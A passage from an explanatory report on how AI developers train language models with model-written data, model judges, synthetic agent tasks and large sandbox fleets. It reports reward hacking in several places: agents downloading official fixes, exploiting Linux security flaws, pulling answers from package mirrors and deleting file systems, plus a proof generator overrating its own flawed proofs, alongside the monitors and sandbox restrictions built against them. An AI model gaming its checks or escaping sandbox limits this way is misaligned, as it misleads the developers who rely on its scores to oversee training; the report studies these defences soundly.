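The second phase, on-policy distillation, deals with this. The student writes an answer, and at each position the teacher computes probabilities for the next token. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Unlike in RL, the student gets a correction at every token, which avoids Kambhampati's objection to R1-Zero's training.

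Alibaba compared the two methods on the 8-billion-parameter model, using only mathematics and coding questions. Both runs started from the same copy, which had already been through the imitation phase. The table gives each run's scores in percent and its computing time.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 55.0 | 42.8 | 42.0 | not given |
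| Imitation, then RL | 67.6 | 55.5 | 52.9 | 17,920 |
| Imitation, then on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 60.3 | 1,800 |

Distillation gave better results than RL in a tenth of the computing time. That figure leaves out the computing time used to train the teacher, which had to go through RL itself. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) notes that Alibaba later used distillation again for small models that also take images.

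Alibaba also claims that distillation widens the range of problems the student can solve. It gave the student 64 tries at each AIME question and counted the questions the student solved at least once. RL left the share unchanged at 90.0 percent for 2024 and 83.3 percent for 2025, while distillation raised it to 93.3 and 86.7 percent. The difference is one question for each year, which is weak evidence about what RL can and cannot teach.

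### DeepSeek's specialists

DeepSeek uses on-policy distillation to combine several models of the same generation. A single model trained on many kinds of task can get worse at some of them. After two further stages of training on general tasks, the score of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B fell from 83.8 to 81.4 percent on AIME 2024 and from 68.4 to 65.7 on LiveCodeBench. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* suggests that the broader training weakened the model's specialised skills, which Alibaba accepted in order to make the model more versatile.

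DeepSeek first trains the skills separately. For V3.2, released in late 2025, it trained specialist models in fields such as mathematics, programming and agent work. It then trained a single model to imitate examples the specialists had generated, and followed this with RL on a mixture of tasks from all the fields. For V4, DeepSeek kept the specialists but replaced the mixed RL with on-policy distillation.

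DeepSeek also trained separate specialists for V4's three levels of reasoning effort, penalising long answers differently at each level. It then used more than ten of these models as teachers for the final one.

*DeepSeek-V4* gives the quantity that this last stage tries to make as small as possible:

L = w₁ D(student ‖ teacher 1) + w₂ D(student ‖ teacher 2) + …

with one term for each teacher. The weights w reflect how important each teacher is. D is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. For a single position in the text, it is

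D = Σ p ln(p / q)

where p is the student's probability for a token, q is the teacher's, and the sum runs over every token in the vocabulary.

Take a position where only two tokens are possible. The student gives each a probability of 0.5, while the teacher gives the first 0.9 and the second 0.1. Then

D = 0.5 ln(0.5 / 0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5 / 0.1) = −0.29 + 0.80 ≈ 0.51

The second token makes D large because the student gives it a much higher probability than the teacher does. If training changes the student's probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2, D falls to about 0.04, and it reaches zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. The divergence is called "reverse" because it weights each token by the student's probability. Weighting by the teacher's probability instead would give about 0.37 before training.

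Many earlier systems saved computation by using only the token the student wrote. In the example, that gives ln(0.5 / 0.9), or −0.59, half the time and ln(0.5 / 0.1), or 1.61, the other half. These estimates still average 0.51, but each one is far from that value. DeepSeek found that this noise often made training unstable, so it computes the full sum over V4's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens.

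Storing that many probabilities for every position would take far too much space. DeepSeek instead saves the teacher's last internal state, a much shorter list of numbers, and recalculates the probabilities from it when needed. It also sorts the training samples by teacher, which suggests that in practice each sample has one teacher, such as the mathematics specialist for a mathematics problem.

This version of the method needs the teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, which commercial online services do not normally provide. A developer can train on text from a competitor's closed model, but for full on-policy distillation it needs a teacher whose weights it has.

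DeepSeek has since extended the method, using over 40 teachers for V4.1-Flash. Some came from different stages of development and may have had different architectures from the student's. Its engineers could change the active teachers and the mix of data during training. Moonshot seems to have adopted a similar design for K3. According to outside notes on its technical report, also titled *Kimi K3*, Moonshot trained nine specialists, divided by field and level of effort, and merged them by on-policy distillation from several teachers.

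### Getting past the teacher

Most of this teaching spreads ability that already exists. Qwen3's strong-to-weak distillation transfers it to smaller models, which remain weaker than the best of their teachers. In the comparison above, the 8-billion-parameter student reached 74.4 percent on AIME 2024, while the largest Qwen3 model scores 85.7. V4's distillation combines the skills of several specialist models in one final model built from the same base. The specialists had already gained those skills through RL.

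Researchers disagree about whether a teacher model's ability limits the quality of the training data it helps produce. *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Post-Training* (2026) accepts that it does for its own synthetic data, and warns that the student may pick up the teacher's biases and false statements. The K2-Horizon developers argue that data made with a teacher's help can be better than the teacher, which is plausible if real documents supply part of the content.

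Some experiments also suggest that a student isn't limited to its teacher's level. *Ask to Distill* (2026) trained a model to write questions that would help a particular student learn the most from a particular teacher. One student then scored about 35 percent on LiveCodeBench, slightly above its teacher's 33.7. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) reports that a weaker model can improve a stronger one during base training. However, its models were small, with teachers of up to 8 billion parameters, and larger teachers did not always work better. The finding is consistent with the idea that a teacher can be useful without being better than the student overall, but it doesn't show that a chain of models would keep improving.

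Qwen3's largest model got its first reasoning examples from QwQ-32B, an earlier Alibaba model with about a seventh as many parameters. Alibaba used Qwen2.5-72B to drop questions that were too easy, then had QwQ-32B write several solutions to each of the rest. Where QwQ-32B kept failing, human annotators judged the answers. Alibaba filtered out solutions that were wrong, guessed or repetitive, or had other faults.

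Alibaba kept this starting set small so that the examples would teach a basic way of reasoning and leave room for RL to improve on it. It then ran RL on 3,995 new questions whose answers could be checked. Over 170 training steps, the new model's AIME 2024 score rose from 70.1 to 85.1 percent. This gain came from the model's own attempts and the checks on them, without a teacher. The new model then wrote the reasoning examples for its next round of fine-tuning.

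V4.1-Flash also outperformed the older and larger V4-Pro on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering. It solved 74.2 percent of the tasks, against 62.7 percent for V4-Pro, although it uses at most a third as many active parameters per token. DeepSeek does not name the 40 teachers, so it is unclear whether V4-Pro was one of them. DeepSeek credits essentially all the gains from post-training to better synthetic data and practice environments. Factual knowledge improved less. On the same test of obscure facts, V4.1-Flash's base model scored 42.3 percent, well above V4-Flash but 13 points below V4-Pro. DeepSeek attributes performance on such questions largely to base training, which comes before the teachers are involved.

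## Reward signals produced by the developers' own models

The specialist models that taught DeepSeek-V4 gained their skills through reinforcement learning (RL), which needs a score for every attempt. A fixed check cannot score a short story, advice about a quarrel with a landlord, or research on an unanswered question, because such tasks have many good answers and no reference answer to compare them with. *Kimi K2* gives writing a research report as its example. A program could count the report's words or look for headings, but a model trained on that score would learn to produce words and headings, not necessarily a good report.

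Developers used to rely on human opinions where they had no other reward signal. Since 2025, DeepSeek and Moonshot have used their own models for much of this judging, and Alibaba has done so in part.

### From human preferences to written judgments

In the older method, annotators compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. The developer then trains a second network, a scalar reward model, to give every answer a single number, r. The numbers for answers A and B imply a probability that people prefer A:

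P = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

P is 0.5 when the two numbers are equal and about 0.73 when A's is higher by 1. When the annotators chose A, training penalises the network by −ln P, which pushes A's number up and B's down. After training on enough comparisons, the network can score answers that no person has read.

Labels for training a reward model are expensive, and the model gives a score without reasons, so it is hard to see what it rewards. A model in training can discover this by trial and error and exploit it, which is known as reward hacking. This happened in DeepSeek's R1 experiment, where the helpfulness reward kept rising while programming scores fell. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes an early precaution. DeepSeek built V3's reward model from V3's own fine-tuned checkpoints and included the reasoning behind each score in the training data. According to DeepSeek,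 this reduced the risk of reward hacking on some tasks.

In spring 2025, Alibaba used three kinds of reward in Qwen3's last round of RL, which covered more than 20 types of task. The first was fixed rules. The second was a score from an older chat model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which Alibaba used only when it had a reference answer but the wording could vary. The older model compared the new model's answer with the reference, which avoids failing a correct answer because of its format. For open-ended requests with no reference answer, the *Qwen3 Technical Report* describes a scalar reward model trained on human preferences.

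DeepSeek was already working on a replacement. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a generative reward model, a language model that writes out its judgments. Given a request and one or more answers, it lists principles that suit the request, critiques each answer against them, and scores each answer from 1 to 10. The principles and scores can vary when it judges the same answers again, so the researchers can add up the scores from many runs. Repeated runs don't help with a scalar model, because it returns the same number every time.

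The researchers first tested whether written principles help a model judge answers. On a set of difficult comparisons, Google's Gemma-2-27B picked the better answer 59.1 percent of the time without principles and 64.0 percent with its own. With principles written by GPT-4o, it reached 68.0 percent, but that figure is inflated because the test used only principles that had already led to the right verdict. GPT-4o gained nothing from its own principles. Evidently, a model can use good criteria even if it can't reliably write them.

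The researchers therefore trained Gemma to write better ones. They had it judge answers for which the best choice was already known, then fine-tuned it on the judgments it got right. They then trained it with RL, using a reward of +1 when it gave the best answer the highest score and −1 otherwise. So the judge itself learned from a fixed check of whether its choice matched an existing label. The table shows how often different judges chose the best answer, both on average over four tests and on the one test that covers tasks with checkable answers.

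| Judge | Average of four tests | Checkable tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model, same base and compatible data | 68.6% | 66.7% |
| Generative model, one judgment | 69.9% | 59.8% |
| Generative model, 32 judgments added up | 71.0% | 60.4% |
| Generative model, best half of 32 judgments | 72.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-4o | 71.3% | 57.6% |

For the fourth row, a second network trained from the same Gemma model picked out the judgments most likely to be sound. The generative model performs more evenly across subjects than the scalar one, but its overall lead is small and it does worse on questions with clear right and wrong answers. On a sample of 300 comparisons, DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length, judged less accurately than a smaller DeepSeek model with some training as a judge.

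These tests also evaluate the judges rather than the models they are used to train. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) warns that a reward model with a higher score on such tests doesn't necessarily produce a better model after RL. Liu and colleagues left testing this for later work.

### Kimi K2 as its own critic

Moonshot used K2 to judge the model's own outputs during training. Moonshot first fine-tuned K2 on a mixture of public and in-house preference data, because it was not a competent judge without such examples.

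During RL, K2 writes several answers to a general request. The same model then acts as a critic, comparing the answers in pairs against a set of rubrics to rank them. With pairwise comparison, the critic doesn't need to keep a consistent scale over thousands of unrelated requests. K2 then learns from the results by much the same RL method as Kimi k1.5.

Some of the rubrics call for general qualities: clarity and relevance, natural conversation, and an objective tone without flattery. Others forbid opening an answer with praise for the user or the question, or explaining why the answer is good. Moonshot added these prohibitions to prevent reward hacking, since both habits might lead a judge to favor an answer without making it any better. Its data team wrote further rubrics for particular kinds of request. K2 can weigh many of the rubrics against its own learned preferences, though Moonshot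 can make some rubrics mandatory.

Moonshot keeps updating the critic during RL with K2's latest attempts at tasks that have a fixed check, because a critic trained only on open-ended answers could drift uncorrected. When two solutions to a mathematics problem give different answers, the check shows which one the critic should have ranked higher. Moonshot expects the improved judgment to carry over to tasks without a check.

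Some of what a critic learns from mathematics scores probably transfers to other tasks. A critic that has learned to notice a gap in an algebraic argument can also notice one in a research report. But mathematics scores don't show whether a letter of condolence is tactless, so the critic has only the rubrics and the original preference data to judge that.

The rubrics can also be wrong. Moonshot admits that its rubrics tend to favour confident answers, even when a question has no clear answer. They penalise disclaimers such as "I might be wrong" and reward a single, definite recommendation, so K2 may overstate its certainty. A more accurate critic wouldn't fix this, because it would apply the same rubrics more strictly.

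By 17 July 2025, more than 3,000 blind votes on the comparison site LMSYS Arena had placed K2 first among open models and fifth overall. These votes are better evidence that people liked K2's answers than its 85 percent win rate in creative writing on Arena-Hard, where a language model judges the answers. Neither result shows how much the critic contributed, because K2 also differed from its rivals in data, size and architecture.

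### Checking proofs

Proofs are a useful test of model judges because experts can usually agree on whether a proof is sound. DeepSeek had left proofs out of R1's training, but in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained one model to check proofs written in ordinary mathematical language and another to write them.

They collected 17,503 problems from a mathematics website and had a version of DeepSeek-V3.2 write proofs. Mathematical experts then scored a sample. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound one with small errors or omissions got 0.5, and a fatally flawed one got 0. DeepSeek trained the checking model, or verifier, by RL to list the problems in a proof and predict the expert's score. If the expert's score is s and the verifier's is s′, the reward is

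R = 1 − |s′ − s|

provided that the answer has the right format. A verifier that gives 1 to a proof the expert scored 0.5 earns 0.5.

Under this reward, the verifier can earn full marks for giving a flawed proof the correct low score, even if it invents the flaw it reports. To prevent this, DeepSeek added a second judge, the meta-verifier, which assesses whether the reported problems exist and justify the score. Experts again supplied the training examples. DeepSeek then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score, so an invented flaw could reduce the reward to zero. The average quality of the analyses, as scored by the meta-verifier itself, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the predicted scores remained as accurate as before.

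The finished verifier became the reward for the model that writes proofs, the generator. DeepSeek also required the generator to assess its own work after each proof. With the right format, its reward is

R = 0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m

where s is now the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the score the generator gave itself, and m is the meta-verifier's score for the self-assessment.

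A fatally flawed proof has a score of s = 0. If the generator rates it as perfect, s′ = 1 and the reward is 0. If the generator correctly explains the flaw and rates the proof 0, the reward is 0.24. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment receives 1. The generator therefore receives some reward for identifying a mistake and much more for fixing it before it finishes.

As the generator improved, its mistakes became subtler and the experts needed longer to find them, so DeepSeek gradually automated the labelling. The verifier analysed each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier voted on every problem the verifier reported. If enough confirmed analyses agreed on the lowest score, the proof received that score. If the votes confirmed none of the reported problems, it received 1. DeepSeek discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. This procedure supplied all the labels in the last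 two rounds of training, and DeepSeek reports that the labels agreed well with expert opinion in spot checks.

For the hardest problems, the final model wrote 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times, and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. Human experts judged that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and gave it 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest where the best human score was 90. The proof for every fully solved problem had passed all 64 checks. Where the model had failed, it had usually identified the real fault in its own proof. The model's verdicts therefore largely matched the experts' on these problems, although the two contests had only 18 problems in total.

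DeepSeek also measured how much the proofs improved when the model criticised and then revised them, but it scored that experiment with its own verifier. *Reward Engine* (2026), a paper on rewards for software agents, cites evidence that asking a model again can account for gains that researchers attribute to criticism.

*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes the training of Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Ultra on 9,597 proof problems. The developers kept most of DeepSeek's reward design but gave the proof a weight of 1 and the self-assessment a weight of 0. They used GPT-5.5, another company's model, as the examiner. The proofs still improved rapidly, so most of the benefit may come from having a good judge of proofs, whether or not the generator also learns to judge them.

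### DeepSeek-V4 as both writer and judge

With V4, DeepSeek extended model judging to other tasks that are hard to verify and stopped using scalar reward models. It assembled tasks with rubrics for the model to attempt during training. The same model then acts as a generative reward model, reasoning about its attempt and scoring it against the rubric. Reinforcement learning improves the model in both roles at once.

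DeepSeek justifies this by arguing that judging draws on the same abilities as answering. A model that reasons better about a legal question should also find more faults in a legal memo. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the scoring is highly robust and the method needed "only a minimal set of diverse human annotations". The annotations presumably give the judge some correct verdicts to learn from, as existing labels did for Liu and colleagues. DeepSeek doesn't state how many annotations it used, and its account of the method includes no accuracy figures for the judge.

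The figures would matter because joint training makes the scores harder to interpret. A fixed reward model, even a flawed one, applies the same standard throughout training, while V4's standard changes along with its answers. If the average score rises, the answers may have improved or the judge may have become more lenient, and only a comparison with an outside standard can distinguish the two. R1's poor performance as a judge is another reason for caution, although V4, unlike R1, was trained directly in judging.

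The change meant DeepSeek no longer needed large sets of human comparisons to train a separate reward model. By the time of V4.1-Flash, its models were also writing many of the tasks and the checks for them.

### When the judge shares the writer's mistake

Suppose a model has wrongly learned that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and it writes this in an essay. When the same model judges the essay, it does not flag the error, and it may even give a lower score to a second essay that corrects it.

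The effect of RL then depends on the other answers in the group. If all eight contain the mistake, it doesn't affect their relative scores, and training leaves the mistake about as likely as before. If some of the answers are right but the judge prefers the wrong ones, training makes the model more likely to repeat the mistake.

Repeated judging removes only some errors. If one check has a 20 percent chance of catching a fault, the probability that 16 independent checks all miss it is 0.8¹⁶, or about 3 percent. This is why DeepSeek's 64 checks work well for slips in a proof. But if the judge lacks a fact needed to spot the fault, its chance of catching it is zero, however many checks are run.

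*MM-ReCoder* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an Alibaba model that reads images, to write code that reproduces a chart. Compared with training without a model judge, using the same 7-billion-parameter model as judge raised the score for overall likeness from 78.6 to 82.6 but lowered the score for details from 84.8 to 81.0. With the 72-billion-parameter version as judge, likeness rose to 83.7 and the detail score was almost unchanged at 84.3. The researchers suspect that the small judge's occasional errors misled the training.

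A judge model can be useful even when it is the same size as the model being trained. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on everyday requests, with another copy of Qwen3-8B as the judge. The trained model's creative writing score on Arena-Hard rose from 33.3 to 61.9. Two scalar reward models of the same size, trained specifically to judge responses, raised the score to 57.9 and 50.9 respectively. A model can improve using a copy of itself as judge because recognising a better answer is often easier than writing one. However, Arena-Hard also uses a language model to grade answers, and that model might share some of the judge's preferences.

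A model may also judge its own work too favourably even when it is capable of finding the flaws. Shao and colleagues found that when they asked the generator to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to declare the proof correct, even where the separate verifier easily found flaws. DeepSeek starts each generator from the verifier's weights, so an inability to spot flaws probably doesn't fully explain this. The model seems to have become less critical of what it had just written when it moved from checking proofs to writing them. DeepSeek responded by adding the reward for honest self-assessment.

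Other biases have simpler remedies. *Reward Engine* notes that model judges are sensitive to the order and presentation of answers. Liu and colleagues shuffled the answers before each judgment so that the first one had no consistent advantage. Moonshot's ban on self-praise deals with one kind of presentation. *Reward Engine* is more cautious than K2 or V4. It tests a reward on counterexamples before use, accepts a repair only if the reward still handles all the earlier cases, and then freezes the reward. Training can still exploit a frozen reward, but the standard stays the same and people can examine it.

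None of these remedies supplies a fact that both the writer and the judge lack. Such a fact has to come from a reference answer, a test, a source document, an expert or a model with different training.

### Reward hacking in long software tasks

Fixed checks have loopholes as well, and a model with internet access has more ways to find them. In a typical software exercise, the model must repair a fault in a real program, and it succeeds if the repaired program passes a set of tests. The official repair is often public on GitHub, so a model can download it and get full marks without working out the repair itself.

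Alibaba used a model to look for such tricks during the training of Qwen3.7-Max, a closed model from May 2026. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.7* reports that the model retrieved and replayed records of training attempts for more than 80 hours. It identified suspicious patterns, wrote rules to detect them, searched for counterexamples and revised the rules. It added 13 rules and flagged 1,618 cases of reward hacking in total.

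Alibaba's chart, reproduced in The Decoder's *Alibaba's latest AI model ran autonomously for 35 hours to optimize code*, shows that the monitoring lasted 86 hours and covered 13,952 attempts, about 12 percent of which were flagged. Some rules caught models copying source files from elsewhere or downloading a fix directly from its web address. The number of flagged cases rose as the model added rules, so the 1,618 cases were not only evidence that led to the 13 rules; the rules caught at least some of them.

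Written rules have an advantage over a judge's opinion because engineers can read them, test them and delete bad ones. Moonshot had used a narrower safeguard for K2, an extra check for answers that falsely claim to have followed an instruction. DeepSeek tries to act earlier. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes a separate agent that inspects the model's coding tasks for ways to cheat before they enter training, and DeepSeek audits tasks again when new runs use them.

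Alibaba describes its flags as accurate but gives no error rate. Some of the 1,618 flagged attempts may have been legitimate, since looking up documentation on GitHub is normal for a programmer. The number of missed cases is even harder to estimate. Alibaba would need people, or an unrelated model, to review a random sample of the roughly 12,000 attempts that Qwen3.7-Max did not flag.

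## Practice environments built by models

The software exercises that Qwen3.7-Max searched for cheating are agentic environments, in which a model works on a task over many steps and receives a score for the result. Suppose the task is to move a customer's flight to another day. The model needs tools, such as functions that search for flights and change bookings. The environment also needs a state that changes as the model acts. Once the model cancels a seat, the next search should show that seat as free, and if it cancelled the wrong one, it should have to continue from that mistake. Reinforcement learning (RL) also needs a check at the end, such as a program that verifies that the database contains exactly one booking on the right date.

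No airline would let a half-trained model practise thousands of times on its real booking system. Moonshot simulated such systems when it trained Kimi K2, citing cost, complexity, privacy and limited access. *K2-Horizon*, which is unrelated to Moonshot's K2, found that live tool servers limit the number of requests and become unstable under heavy use.

To build an imitation by hand, someone has to program the tools, fill a database, write the request and work out how to check the result. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on about 85,000 agent tasks. At one working day per task, one person would have needed almost 400 years to build them. Tasks also go out of date as the model improves.

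### Kimi K2's simulated tools and customers

Moonshot's 2025 pipeline for K2 starts with descriptions of what each tool does, what input it takes and what it returns. Moonshot collected more than 3,000 real tools from GitHub that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside software. It then divided broad categories, such as financial trading and robot control, into specific applications and generated over 20,000 invented tools for them.

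Next, Moonshot created thousands of agents by combining different instructions with different selections of tools. It generated tasks for each agent, from simple to complex. Each task had a rubric listing the criteria for success, the expected use of tools and points to check along the way.

In a made-up example, an agent works for a letting company and has tools for looking up tenants, booking engineers and sending messages. Its task is to get a tenant's heating repaired. The rubric requires it to find the right tenancy before booking anyone and to confirm the time with the tenant.

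One language model plays the tenant, with a personality and writing style different from those of other simulated users. A tool simulator stands in for the company's software, so no actual tenant database or booking system is needed. When the agent calls the booking tool, the simulator returns a plausible reply and updates its record of the situation, so the appointment still exists when the agent looks it up later. Sometimes the simulator instead returns an error or a partial failure, such as the first engineer being unavailable.

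Finally, a judge model checks each whole attempt against the rubric, and Moonshot keeps only the successful ones. It generated tens of thousands of examples this way and used them for supervised fine-tuning. This is rejection sampling, as in R1's training, but a model judges the attempts instead of a fixed check.

A simulator that differs from the real software can train K2 to make mistakes. If the simulator accepts a date written as "3 May" but real booking software rejects it, K2 learns to write dates that will fail. The K2-Horizon developers also use a language model to simulate tools. They give it the tools' documentation and have it check every call for inputs that are missing, invented or of the wrong data type. Their simulated users see only the agent's final replies, because a real customer would not see its reasoning or tool calls.

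These checks enforce the documented format, but a correctly formatted reply can still be unrealistic. Moonshot acknowledges this limit of simulation, so for coding tasks it added real sandboxes that run the model's code and report which tests pass.

### DeepSeek-V3.2's working programs

DeepSeek relied less on invented environments. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) lists the agent tasks used in the model's RL training:

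| Type of task | Number of tasks | Environment | Requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 50,275 | real | written by models |
| Repairing software | 24,667 | real | taken from existing sources |
| Solving problems by running code | 5,908 | real | taken from existing sources |
| General tasks | 4,417 | synthetic | written by models |

In 95 percent of the tasks, the model worked in real environments, using actual search services, coding tools and notebooks for running code. But models wrote the requests for 64 percent of the tasks, and none came from actual conversations with users. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) concludes from the reports on V3.2, K2, Qwen3 and other models that synthetic data forms the core of RL for agents. For V3.2, that is true of the requests but not of the environments.

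For software repair, DeepSeek started with millions of fault reports from GitHub, each paired with the change that programmers proposed to fix it. It used rules and a language model to filter out poor pairs. An agent running on V3.2 then installed the software each remaining project needed and ran its tests. DeepSeek accepted an environment only if the programmers' repair made at least one failing test pass and broke none that had passed. This requirement catches environments that don't work, even if the agent reports that they do.

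For the search tasks, which had no such repair to test against, one agent picked an obscure person, place or thing mentioned on the web, researched it with search tools and wrote a question and answer. Several other agents, using different checkpoints or instructions, then tried to answer the question. Another agent checked all the answers by searching, and DeepSeek kept the question only if the original answer was right and all the others were wrong.

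This selects hard questions, but it makes the last check very important. Suppose 2 percent of the original answers are wrong, and the other agents miss 20 percent of the sound questions. Without the check, DeepSeek would keep about 20 sound questions for every 2 with wrong answers, so the share of questions with wrong answers would rise from 2 to about 9 percent.

An agent built everything for the 4,417 general tasks. Given a category such as travel planning, it found data on the web or generated some, stored it in a database, and wrote tools for using it. In DeepSeek's example, one tool lists the hotels in a city and another gives the weather there on a given date. Unlike K2's simulated tools, these are working programs that return the same answer each time unless the data changes.

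The agent next wrote a simple task and two Python functions, one to solve the task and one to check the solution. The solving function could call the tools and do calculations but could not read the database directly, so a successful solution showed that the tools were enough to solve the task. If the solution failed the check, the agent rewrote either function until the solution passed. The agent then made the task harder in several rounds, updating both functions and adding tools where necessary.

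One finished task is to plan a three-day trip starting from Hangzhou without repeating any city, hotel, restaurant or attraction. If the hotel on the second day costs at least 800 yuan, that day's two restaurants must cost less than 350 yuan in total and have at least four stars each, and the attraction must cost less than 120 yuan. The rules are looser for cheaper hotels.

Such a task is hard to solve but easy to check. With ten cities to choose from, each with ten hotels, twenty restaurants and ten attractions, there are about 40 quadrillion possible itineraries. The checker only has to look up the hotels, restaurants and attractions in the itinerary the model submits.

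DeepSeek kept only the tasks that V3.2 solved at least once in 100 attempts, which is a low bar. A task that the model solves 1 percent of the time has a 63 percent chance of being kept, but a group of 16 attempts at it has only about a 15 percent chance of including a success. Many of the tasks may therefore have taught the model little until it improved.

The filter removes impossible tasks, but not tasks whose checkers are too lenient. The same agent writes the solution and the checker, so both may contain the same misunderstanding. When they disagree, the agent can weaken the checker to make them agree. The Hangzhou request itself omits a budget rule for hotels under 200 yuan.

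DeepSeek also had to get V3.2 to start combining long reasoning with tool use. It had examples of each but none of both together, so it wrote instructions telling the model to call tools while it reasoned. The model did this only some of the time, but often enough for RL to reinforce it.

DeepSeek's finished V3.2 model did fairly well on tool-use tests whose environments it had not seen in RL. It scored 45.9 on MCP-Universe and 38.0 on MCP-Mark, compared with 35.6 and 20.4 for Moonshot's K2 Thinking. The best closed models in DeepSeek's comparison scored 50.7 and 50.9, respectively. These results reflect all of V3.2's training, including the search and coding tasks. They also reflect heavy spending on RL, which had passed 10 percent of the cost of base training.

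### Training a model to build tasks

DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash specifically to build tasks. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* defines a task as a problem, an environment and a system for verifying the result. The training rewards difficulty, meaning that the task is not trivial, and correctness, meaning that its three parts have no serious flaws.

The rewards for difficulty and correctness each make up for a weakness in the other. A model rewarded only for difficulty could produce unsolvable tasks, for example by leaving out a file the solution needs, while one rewarded only for correctness could produce trivial tasks. DeepSeek decided to train the model to build tasks because its ability to do so was, in the company's words, "far from perfect".

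Ideas for general tasks now come partly from real work. DeepSeek encourages its employees and outside partners to use its latest model in their jobs and to send back records and feedback if they wish. It uses these to see which business programs people connect to the model, then builds imitations with the same input formats, outputs and restrictions. It also reconstructs cases where the model failed so that the model can practise on them.

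For coding, DeepSeek uses difficult sessions from the same people along with popular GitHub projects. Several agents turn each project into a task:

1. The first checks that the project runs in a container and that a program can verify the result. It chooses a starting point in the project's history, plans some complex changes and decides what the tests should cover.
2. Another installs the software, writes the task description, and removes any traces of the solution.
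3. Several other agents then attempt the task.
4. An inspector reviews the environment and the attempts, looking for factual errors, opportunities to cheat, and tests that don't match the description.
5. If the task fails the inspection, a repair agent corrects it, adjusts tests that are too easy or too hard, and sends it back for another check.

The third step provides evidence that can't be obtained by reading the task alone. If several agents produce sensible solutions and all fail the tests, the description probably leaves out a requirement. But agents that run on the same model may all make the same mistake, and DeepSeek does not name the models it used.

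### One task in several frameworks

An agent also needs a framework, the program that passes its commands to the tools and returns the results. A model trained in only one framework may depend on that framework's peculiarities. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, DeepSeek's V3.2 scored 46.4 in Anthropic's framework, Claude Code, but 39.3 in another, Terminus. Much of the gap may be because DeepSeek had to turn off long reasoning for the Terminus run, as Terminus was incompatible with the way V3.2 keeps its reasoning between steps.

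In training Qwen3.7-Max, Alibaba kept the task, the framework and the checker separate, so a developer can reuse each one with different versions of the others. For example, a thousand tasks and five frameworks give 5,000 combinations, although the model still sees only a thousand different problems.

DeepSeek took a similar approach with V4.1-Flash, training it in several versions of Claude Code, in the frameworks OpenCode and Pi, and in its own DeepSeek Harness. A control program converts the records from all of them into one format for training. Scores on DeepSWE kept rising as RL continued, across versions of Claude Code and the other frameworks. DeepSeek also merged models from separate runs into a single starting point for the next run, which brought further gains.

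Less is known about Moonshot's tasks for K3. *Kimi K3* describes RL on general, agentic and coding tasks at several levels of reasoning effort, with attempts of up to a million tokens. Moonshot says this training helps the model combine skills and work reliably on long tasks.

### Millions of sandboxes

Each attempt at such a task needs its own sandbox so that it can't change files another attempt is using. In 2025, K2's training system could run more than 10,000 sandboxes at once. DeepSeek now operates on a much larger scale, according to Huang, Tang and colleagues' (2026) paper on its sandbox platform, *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)*.

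DSec consists of several large clusters, which DeepSeek calls scale units. One unit has nearly 160 machines with 30,000 processor cores and about 250 terabytes of memory. The unit runs about 3 million sandboxes on a typical day, with a peak of about 380,000 at once. Training V4.1-Flash required millions of sandboxes at the same time, so it must have used several units.

Demand comes in bursts because one training or testing job can request up to 32,000 sandboxes. Three million sandboxes a day averages 35 per second, but a unit can create more than 5,000 per second. These figures count attempts and tests, not different tasks. If a model tries each task 16 times, 3 million sandboxes cover fewer than 190,000 tasks.

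At the peak, about 13 sandboxes share each processor core. This works because each sandbox spends most of its time waiting for the language model's next command. Memory is harder to share because each sandbox must keep its files and running programs for the whole attempt. The machines that host the sandboxes mainly use ordinary processors rather than the AI chips that US export controls restrict, though the model still runs on AI chips.

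DSec offers four kinds of sandbox. Short jobs, such as running a solution to a contest problem, use containers started in advance. Most software tasks get their own container, which starts quickly but shares the core of the host machine's operating system. Security exercises and tasks that involve operating a computer use microVMs, small virtual machines that are better isolated but slower to start. Full virtual machines run complete systems such as Android.

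Long attempts also have to survive interruptions. DeepSeek sometimes takes AI chips away from a training job while the agents are still working on their tasks. DSec runs the sandboxes on separate machines, so it can pause them, save their state and resume later. Moonshot also preserves the state of attempts and sandboxes for K3's longest tasks.

codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* reports that K3's training used 51 million microVM sandboxes. One of DeepSeek's scale units would take 17 days to run that many at its typical rate. Moonshot and the open-source project kvcache-ai released AgentENV, the software that runs K3's sandboxes, under the MIT licence on 27 July 2026, according to Open Source For You's *Moonshot AI, kvcache-ai Open Source AgentENV To Scale Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Other developers can therefore run environments the way Moonshot does,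 but they still need their own tasks.

Sandboxes also have to contain the agents. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that agents frequently attempted reward hacking. Some exploited recently disclosed security flaws in Linux components, and others got answers from package mirrors, the servers programmers download software from. Agents also crashed their environments by deleting essential programs or the whole file system.

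DeepSeek responded by restricting what each sandbox can access. For example, a task can allow downloads from the main Python library while blocking the one for JavaScript. An agent that crashes its environment fails the task, so training makes that behaviour less likely.

### What connects the tasks to real work

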